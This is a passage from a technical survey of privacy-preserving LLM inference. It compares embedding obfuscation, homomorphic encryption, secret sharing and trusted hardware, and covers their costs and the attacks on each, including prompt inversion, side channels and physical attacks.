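The version with the highest estimated leakage, 6 billion units per token, leaked the least to the lookup attack. That estimate can't be a real amount of information, since a token carries at most 11.8 units. On average, the estimation method can overestimate leakage but not underestimate it, so such a large value means that the method failed, not that the text was exposed. A stronger attack might still recover more from that version than the lookup did.

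Even a correct estimate for the whole vector would be an average over inputs. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 equally likely notes, and its transform turns 999 of them into the same meaningless vector and sends the last one unaltered. The mutual information is only 0.008 units, because 999 times out of 1,000 the operator learns almost nothing, but the patient whose note is sent unaltered has no privacy. Local differential privacy would rule out this transform, because its inequality has to hold for every pair of inputs, and no finite $\epsilon$ satisfies it here.

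The version trained with all the terms may have a milder form of this problem. On prompts with personal information, the lookup missed 86.8% of tokens but still recovered 47% of the personal information, so the few tokens the transform failed to hide seem to have included many of the sensitive ones. Roberts and colleagues don't report this test for the large models.

Against Stained Glass Transform, BeamClean did no better than the lookup, but it had to estimate the noise. An adversary with a copy of the transform could compute $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for each candidate text and score the candidates exactly. That attack would be a much better test of learned noise.

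*Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* also reports that learned protection beats plain noise. Its adapters had the lowest attack accuracy of any method with "usable perplexity", which it defines as below 1,000. The unprotected models in the OSNIP tests had perplexities between 6 and 10, so a method could meet that threshold and still badly damage the model.

### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

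*No Free Lunch Theorem for Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference* claims a general limit on all such methods. Let $\epsilon_p$ be the privacy leakage, meaning how much more of the prompt an attacker recovers from the protected version than from an unrelated one. Let $\epsilon_u$ be the loss of usefulness. The theorem says that

$$\frac{C_2}{C_1}\,\epsilon_p + \epsilon_u \ge C_2 \cdot \mathrm{TV}(P, \breve{P})$$

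where $P$ is the distribution of the plain embeddings, $\breve{P}$ is a distribution unrelated to the prompt, and TV is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. The right-hand side doesn't depend on the protection method, so a client can't make both losses vanish.

The proof relies on the fact that protected embeddings can't be close to both the plain embeddings and the unrelated ones. One lemma shows that moving them away from the plain embeddings makes them less useful, and another shows that keeping them away from the unrelated ones leaks information.

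The strength of the theorem depends mostly on its constants. $C_2$ is half of a number $\alpha$, which the theorem assumes to be positive. Roughly, this assumption requires a substantial share of the protected embeddings to be worse than the best possible embedding by more than $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 on a scale where perfect accuracy is 1, the required loss for a method with no leakage is up to 5 points of accuracy, depending on the distance between the two distributions.

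But designers such as Cao and colleagues look for embeddings that are far from the originals and work just as well. If they succeeded completely, no positive $\alpha$ would exist and the theorem wouldn't apply. So the theorem assumes that hiding the input reduces accuracy, which is the point in dispute. The assumption is reasonable for plain random noise. For learned transforms, the lower bound on $\epsilon$ is more useful, since it follows from accuracy alone.

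The floor applies only to answers that the server computes from $z$ alone. If the user's device helps to produce the answer, it can get around the floor by using the original input and the noise it added, neither of which the server has. In the extreme case, the device computes the entire answer and $\epsilon$ is 0.

Mai and colleagues took this approach in 2023 with Split-and-Denoise. According to *BeamClean*, the user adds Laplace noise to the embeddings under local differential privacy, then cleans up the vectors that the model returns. The clean-up doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the server never sees the result. But Mai and colleagues tested their noise mainly against the lookup, which misses much of what BeamClean recovers from Laplace noise. The method also works best when the server returns a single vector for a whole text, as in search or classification. For a long reply, the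 device would have to correct the model's output repeatedly.

*SpliTEE* (September 2026) runs the trusted part of the work in sealed hardware and adds noise to what leaves it. Its attacker tries to rebuild prompts from the queries, keys and values that the attention layers use. Without noise, 71.8% of the tokens in the attacker's reconstructions were correct, rising to 89.2% after a further step restored the garbled text. With noise at $\epsilon = 1$, an attacker who knew how the system made its noise got 13.1% correct, or 14.9% after restoration. Some of these matches may be chance, since unrelated prompts also share common words.

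## Encryption and sealed hardware compared with obfuscation

With most of the transforms described so far, the operator runs the model on ordinary numbers and can read the answer. *Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference in Practice* (Andreoletti, Rudi and colleagues, 2026) compares the alternatives by a stricter standard, that only the client can read the prompt and the reply. Homomorphic encryption, secret sharing and sealed hardware can all meet that standard, and each replaces trust in the operator with a different assumption.

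### The encryption game

Cryptographers test encryption with the same indistinguishability game that accurate transforms fail. The adversary picks two messages of the same length, $x_0$ and $x_1$, receives the encryption of one, $\text{Enc}(x_b)$, and must say which it was. The referee draws a new secret key for each game, and the adversary can encrypt as many other messages as it likes before guessing.

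Holding the model doesn't help an adversary break the encryption. Suppose an operator could run the model on an encrypted note and learn the patient's sex. A player in the security game could then submit one note about a man and one about a woman, use the operator's method on the ciphertext (the encrypted message), and win by telling which note was encrypted. The rules already let the player know and compute anything except the key, so the player can use the model's weights too. The operator's method would therefore break the encryption, and it would work just as well for someone who didn't operate a model.

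An operator who runs $f$ on an obfuscated scan gets the label "malignant". If the operator runs $f$ on an encrypted scan, they get $\text{Enc}(\text{malignant})$, which they can't distinguish from $\text{Enc}(\text{benign})$. Only the clinic has the key to decrypt the result.

The operator can't use the result to test guesses about the input either. Vocabulary matching runs candidate tokens through the model and looks for one that reproduces what the clinic sent. The operator could encrypt the word "mass", but encryption uses fresh randomness every time, so two encryptions of the same word look unrelated. It could also encrypt its own question, such as "How old is the patient?", and add it after the clinic's note, but the model's answer would be encrypted under the clinic's key. The theorems of Carlini and colleagues don't apply here, because their adversary must be able to read the classifiers'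 output.

*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the weights as public, so every adversary in its setting has the model.

### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a server add and multiply numbers that it can't read. A small example shows how addition works. Let the clinic's secret key be 41, and let all arithmetic wrap around at 1,000, so that 1,323 becomes 323. To encrypt a small whole number $m$, the clinic picks a random number $a$ and a small random error $e$, and sends the pair $(a, b)$, where

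$$b = 41a + 100m + e$$

1. To encrypt 2, the clinic picks $a = 12$ and $e = 3$. Then $b = 492 + 200 + 3 = 695$, and it sends (12, 695).
2. To encrypt 3, it picks $a = 25$ and $e = -2$. Then $b = 1{,}323$, which wraps around to 323, and it sends (25, 323).
3. The server adds the pairs and gets (37, 1,018), which wraps around to (37, 18).
4. The clinic computes $18 - 41 \times 37 = -1{,}499$, which wraps around to 501. It rounds this to the nearest hundred, 500, and reads the answer as 5.

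The server has added 2 and 3 without learning either number or the sum. It can also multiply an encrypted number by a public weight. Doubling (12, 695), the ciphertext for 2, gives (24, 390), which the clinic decrypts to 406 and reads as 4.

Anyone could find this key by trying all 1,000 possibilities, but real keys consist of thousands of numbers. Without the errors, an adversary who knew some of the messages could write down exact equations for the key and solve them. The errors turn this into a problem called learning with errors, which nobody has found an efficient way to solve. Most encrypted language models use a scheme called CKKS, and its security depends on a close relative of that problem. The clinic has to keep its key safe and trust that the problem is hard, but it doesn't have to trust the server with its data.

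Errors also slow the method down. Doubling the first pair doubled its error from 3 to 6, and an error of more than 50 would make the clinic round to the wrong answer. Errors grow in a real ciphertext too, so the server can do only a limited number of successive multiplications before it has to refresh the ciphertext with a slow operation called bootstrapping.

#### Functions that aren't sums and products

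Language models also use functions such as exponentials and division, which CKKS can't compute directly. Designers approximate them with polynomials, which need only addition and multiplication. For example, $1 + x + x^2/2$ is close to $e^x$ only near zero. At $x = 0.1$ it gives 1.105, which is right to three decimal places. At $x = -5$ it gives 8.5, while the true value is 0.007.

A designer therefore has to know in advance how large the numbers inside the model will get. Fan and colleagues measured the range on sample texts and added a safety margin, because a new prompt could produce numbers outside it. In *ROSETTA*, Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026) tried two earlier systems' polynomials on Llama-3-8B, and the results diverged because the model's numbers fell outside the expected range. Their own method raised perplexity by an average of 1.4% on four models of about that size, which they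 measured by putting the same approximations into an unencrypted model.

These functions account for more than 70% of the time needed to generate a token, according to the ROSETTA paper. Softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the total, shows why. CKKS handles the exponentials well because it can pack 32,768 numbers into one ciphertext and process them together. But the division needs the reciprocal of a single number, which leaves nearly all of that capacity unused. ROSETTA computes only the reciprocal with another encryption scheme, TFHE, which looks up the result in an encrypted table. On 1,024 scores, this cut the time from 44.1 seconds to 22.2.

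#### What it costs

Reading a prompt and generating a reply are separate tasks. Fan and colleagues built THEMIS to read prompts, and *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides similar work among several graphics processors. ROSETTA and the system in *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) generate the reply one token at a time. AR-HE, the system in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026), also chooses each token under encryption, so the client can go offline until the reply is finished.

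| System | Model | Job | Nvidia processors | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurboFHE | BERT-Base | Process one text | 1 H100 | 15.0 s |
| TurboFHE | Llama-3-8B | Read a 128-token prompt | 1 H100 | 94.5 s |
| TurboFHE | Llama-3-8B | Read a 128-token prompt | 8 H100s | 25.3 s |
| THEMIS | Llama-3-8B | Read a 128-token prompt | 1 H100 | 366.4 s |
| Cachemir | Llama-3-8B | Generate one token | 1 A100 | 97 s |
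| ROSETTA | Llama-3-8B | Generate one token | 1 A100 | 311 s |
| AR-HE | GPT-2 small | Generate one token, client offline | GPU server | 544 s |

A 200-token summary of the clinic's note would take more than five hours at Cachemir's published speed and more than 17 at ROSETTA's. Both figures come from adding up the measured times of separate steps. They are hard to compare because Cachemir took 8.16 minutes per token when the ROSETTA team rebuilt it in its own software, five times as long as the Cachemir paper reports. ROSETTA is faster than the rebuilt version but slower than the published one.

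Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, estimate that encrypted inference is roughly 10,000 times slower than ordinary inference. They count 20 systems that have run language models under the CKKS encryption scheme, and none of those models has more than 8 billion parameters. Only a fifth of the implementations kept the whole prompt encrypted and ran a standard model without retraining it or replacing parts of it.

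Classification takes much less computation, because the model reads the text once and returns a label. On one A100, TurboFHE runs BERT-Base, an older language model that developers often use for classification, in 24.6 seconds, compared with the 602 seconds reported for THOR on the same type of processor in 2025. A clinic that only wanted to sort messages by department might accept a 25-second wait.

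Encryption also makes the data much larger. With Cachemir's settings, a ciphertext of 32,768 numbers can take up to about 9.6 megabytes, whereas the plain numbers would fit in 65 kilobytes. A 128-token prompt for Llama-3-8B would fill 16 of these ciphertexts, or about 154 megabytes. The server needs around 17 gigabytes for the encrypted KV cache of a 1,024-token text, and hundreds of gigabytes for the weights in the format the calculation requires. However, the client only sends its encrypted input and receives the encrypted result, with no exchanges in between.

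### Secret sharing

Secret sharing splits each number among several servers so that no server can learn anything from its own share. To share the number 7 between two servers, the clinic could send 12 to server A and −5 to server B. To share 3, it could send −4 to A and 7 to B. Each server then adds its two shares, which gives 8 for A and 2 for B, and the clinic adds these results to get 10. Multiplying by a public weight is just as simple. Doubling the shares of 7 gives 24 and −10, which add up to 14.

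In a real system, the clinic draws the shares at random and the arithmetic wraps around at a large number, so Server A is equally likely to receive 12 whatever the secret is. *A Survey on Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Inference* (Baranski, 2024) points out that with two servers, the client has to provide its input only once and the servers do the heavy computation.

The clinic has to assume that the two servers don't cooperate, since together they could add 12 and −5 to get the secret. If they don't cooperate, neither can learn the secret, however much computing power it has. PrivDFS and Cascade, which also divide the work among servers, don't offer this guarantee. Homomorphic encryption doesn't either, because a server with unlimited computing power could try every key. Baranski calls its privacy "information-theoretic", but that would mean it held even against such a server.

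Attention requires the servers to multiply secrets by each other, and they can't do this separately. Suppose they hold shares of $x = 7$ and $y = 3$. One common method has a helper prepare shares of two random numbers, say $p = 5$ and $q = 2$, and of their product, 10. The servers then tell each other enough to work out $x - p = 2$ and $y - q = 1$. These differences reveal nothing, because neither server knows $p$ or $q$. The product is

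$$xy = pq + (x-p)q + (y-q)p + (x-p)(y-q) = 10 + 4 + 5 + 2 = 21$$

and each server can compute its share of 21 from its shares of $p$, $q$ and $pq$. The method is exact, but each multiplication requires the servers to send data to each other, and a language model does an enormous number of them. Prem AI's *Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference*, a summary of the Andreoletti survey by a company where two of its authors work, puts the cost at seconds to minutes per token for large models. Baranski mentions an older system that needed 560 megabytes of traffic to run ResNet-32, a small image classifier.

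#### The clinic as the second party

A clinic that can't find two independent companies can hold one of the shares itself. Zhang, Javidnia and colleagues (2026), in *CryptoGen*, combine this with homomorphic encryption, which suits the large matrix multiplications, while secret sharing suits functions such as softmax. The system has to switch between the two, and a standard way to do so is as follows:

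1. The server multiplies the encrypted data by its weights and gets an encrypted result, say $\text{Enc}(7)$.
2. It adds a random number, say 5, and sends the clinic $\text{Enc}(12)$.
3. The clinic decrypts this and gets 12, and the server keeps −5. They now hold shares of 7.
4. Together they compute the function on their shares. The clinic encrypts its share of the result, and the server adds its own to get the encrypted result for the next layer.

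For prompts of 128 to 512 tokens, CryptoGen generated each token 4.4 to 7.6 times faster than earlier systems designed for classification. Most of the gain came from reusing an encrypted KV cache, which the earlier systems couldn't do. Zhang and colleagues tested CryptoGen on GPT-2, a much smaller model than Llama-3-8B. The clinic's computer has to stay online and work through every layer with the server.

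### Sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that its owner can't look into. The processor isolates the program running there from the rest of the system, including the operating system, and encrypts its data before writing it to memory. The model runs on unencrypted text inside this environment.

The clinic needs to know that the sealed environment is real before it sends anything. It checks this through remote attestation:

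1. The processor produces a report that identifies the hardware and gives a fingerprint of the software in the sealed environment. It signs the report with a key that ultimately depends on the manufacturer.
2. The clinic checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of software it trusts.
3. The clinic and the sealed environment agree on a new encryption key.
4. The clinic sends the encrypted note. The software decrypts it inside, runs the model and encrypts the reply.

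In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025) designed a chat protocol of this kind for Nvidia's H100 processor, which has a confidential mode. The protocol signs each message and includes a number used only once, so that nobody can alter a message or replay an old one.

Sealed hardware slows a model much less than encrypted computing does. In *Proof-of-Concept for Private Local-to-Cloud LLM Chat via Trusted Execution Environments*, a simple setup ran 1.87 times slower than normal because the machine had to encrypt everything passing between its main processor and its graphics processor. Prem AI considers sealed hardware the only current approach that runs full-scale language models with acceptable delays.

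The clinic now has to trust the manufacturer to design the chip securely and protect its keys. It also has to trust the software running inside the hardware. Attestation can prove which program is running, but someone has to read the code to check that it doesn't copy prompts into a log.

#### Attacks on the seal

A side channel is information that escapes through the way a computation runs, such as its timing, power use, or pattern of memory access. The processor may encrypt what a sealed program reads, but the operator's system software can still detect which block of memory it read. Computers usually manage memory in blocks of 4,096 bytes. One row of Qwen3.8-27B's embedding table takes 10,240 bytes at two bytes per number, so it covers more than two blocks. If the sealed program looked up the clinic's tokens in ordinary memory, the sequence of blocks would reveal nearly all of the note.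 The clinic could avoid this leak by looking up the vectors itself and sending them encrypted.

Prem AI acknowledges that researchers have found side-channel flaws in several of these products. Yaluhin (2026) found in *SoK* that every surveyed scheme based on trusted hardware ignores side-channel attacks, even though the hardware is most vulnerable to them.

Physical attacks are a particular problem here because the operator owns the machine. In 2025, academic teams published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that place a small device between the processor and its memory chips. Some of them extracted keys used to sign attestation reports. An operator with such a key could run any software on an unsealed machine and send the clinic a false report with a valid signature. Intel and AMD replied that they don't promise protection against attacks that require this physical access.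 That may be acceptable to a clinic worried about a dishonest employee with remote access to the servers, but not to one worried about the company running the data centre.

### What each method leaves exposed

None of the three methods automatically hides the length of the prompt. Fan and colleagues list the sequence length and running time as public, and they exclude side channels and servers that break the protocol. The clinic could pad every note to the same length, but the server would then do as much work for every note as for the longest one. Some encrypted systems also leave part of the prompt unencrypted to save time. In TurboFHE's Llama-3-8B test, this part was two fixed tokens at the start that contained no information about the user. A designer who left more of the prompt public would have to decide correctly what was sensitive.

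The length of the reply is harder to hide. A server that works on encrypted tokens can't read the marker that ends a text. Either the client tells it when to stop, which reveals the length, or both sides agree on a fixed number of steps, and any steps after the reply ends are wasted. Sealed hardware can read the marker, but if it sends the reply one token at a time, an observer can count the messages and time the gaps between them. Unless the software pads the messages, their sizes also reveal roughly how long each word is.

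| Method | What the clinic trusts instead of the operator | Can the operator read the answer? | What else the operator can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most obfuscation | That nobody reverses the transform | Yes | Lengths, timing and whatever an attack recovers |
| Homomorphic encryption | That a mathematical problem is hard | No | Prompt length and running time |
| Secret sharing | That the parties don't pool their shares | No | Lengths, timing and the amount of traffic |
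| Sealed hardware | The manufacturer, the software inside and the physical security of the machine | No | Lengths, timing and possibly memory access |

An encrypted answer can also leak through what the client does next. Moran and Juvekar's attack on encrypted images only requires the server to learn whether a small change to the image changed the answer. A clinic that resends a request whenever the result looks wrong could give a dishonest server that information. The clinic can prevent this by responding the same way whatever the answer is.

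### The designers' case for obfuscation

Yaluhin compared secure computation, trusted hardware, obfuscation, noise, and combinations of trusted hardware and obfuscation on performance, usefulness and fit with the threat. None did well on more than two of the three. *Privacy in LLMs*, a blog post from Yaluhin's employer, ChainSafe, concludes that each team has to work out which limit it can't relax for its application. Designers of obfuscation give up some protection against a determined adversary for speed and ease of use.

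Obfuscation is much faster than encryption. Encrypted systems have run models of up to 8 billion parameters, taking minutes per token, while AloePri ran a 671-billion-parameter model at ordinary speed. Among the methods compared here, sealed hardware is the only other practical way to get replies from a large model within seconds.

Obfuscation is also easier to install. The operator needs at most a server that accepts vectors instead of text, and doesn't need processors with a confidential mode, a second company or a new way of doing arithmetic. This could suit a government ministry with a data centre full of older processors. Obfuscation also doesn't fail because of a flaw in a particular chip, although it may fail for other reasons.

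Designers can also reasonably defend obfuscation as protection against a casual reader. Prompts end up in error logs, debugging screens and backups, where a support engineer might see them by accident. The engineer would learn nothing from glancing at a list of 5,120 numbers. Ordinary encryption can protect the logs and backups better, just as VEILKV protects a stored KV cache, but obfuscation also helps with a debugging screen that shows the model's live input, where encryption doesn't.

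Obfuscation without per-client secrets stops protecting prompts once somebody writes a script for the attack, because an engineer who would never have worked out the attack can still run the script. A nearest-neighbour lookup takes a few lines of code, and the directions that undo Roopa and Roopa's transform work on everyone's prompts. A keyed design such as AloePri holds up better because a script would have to recover each client's secrets separately.

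A client could also run an obfuscated prompt inside sealed hardware, so that an attacker who got past the seal would find protected vectors instead of text. The extra layer would add little overhead, but it would improve security only if the transform's key stayed outside the sealed machine, because an attacker probing the memory could copy a key stored there along with the vectors.
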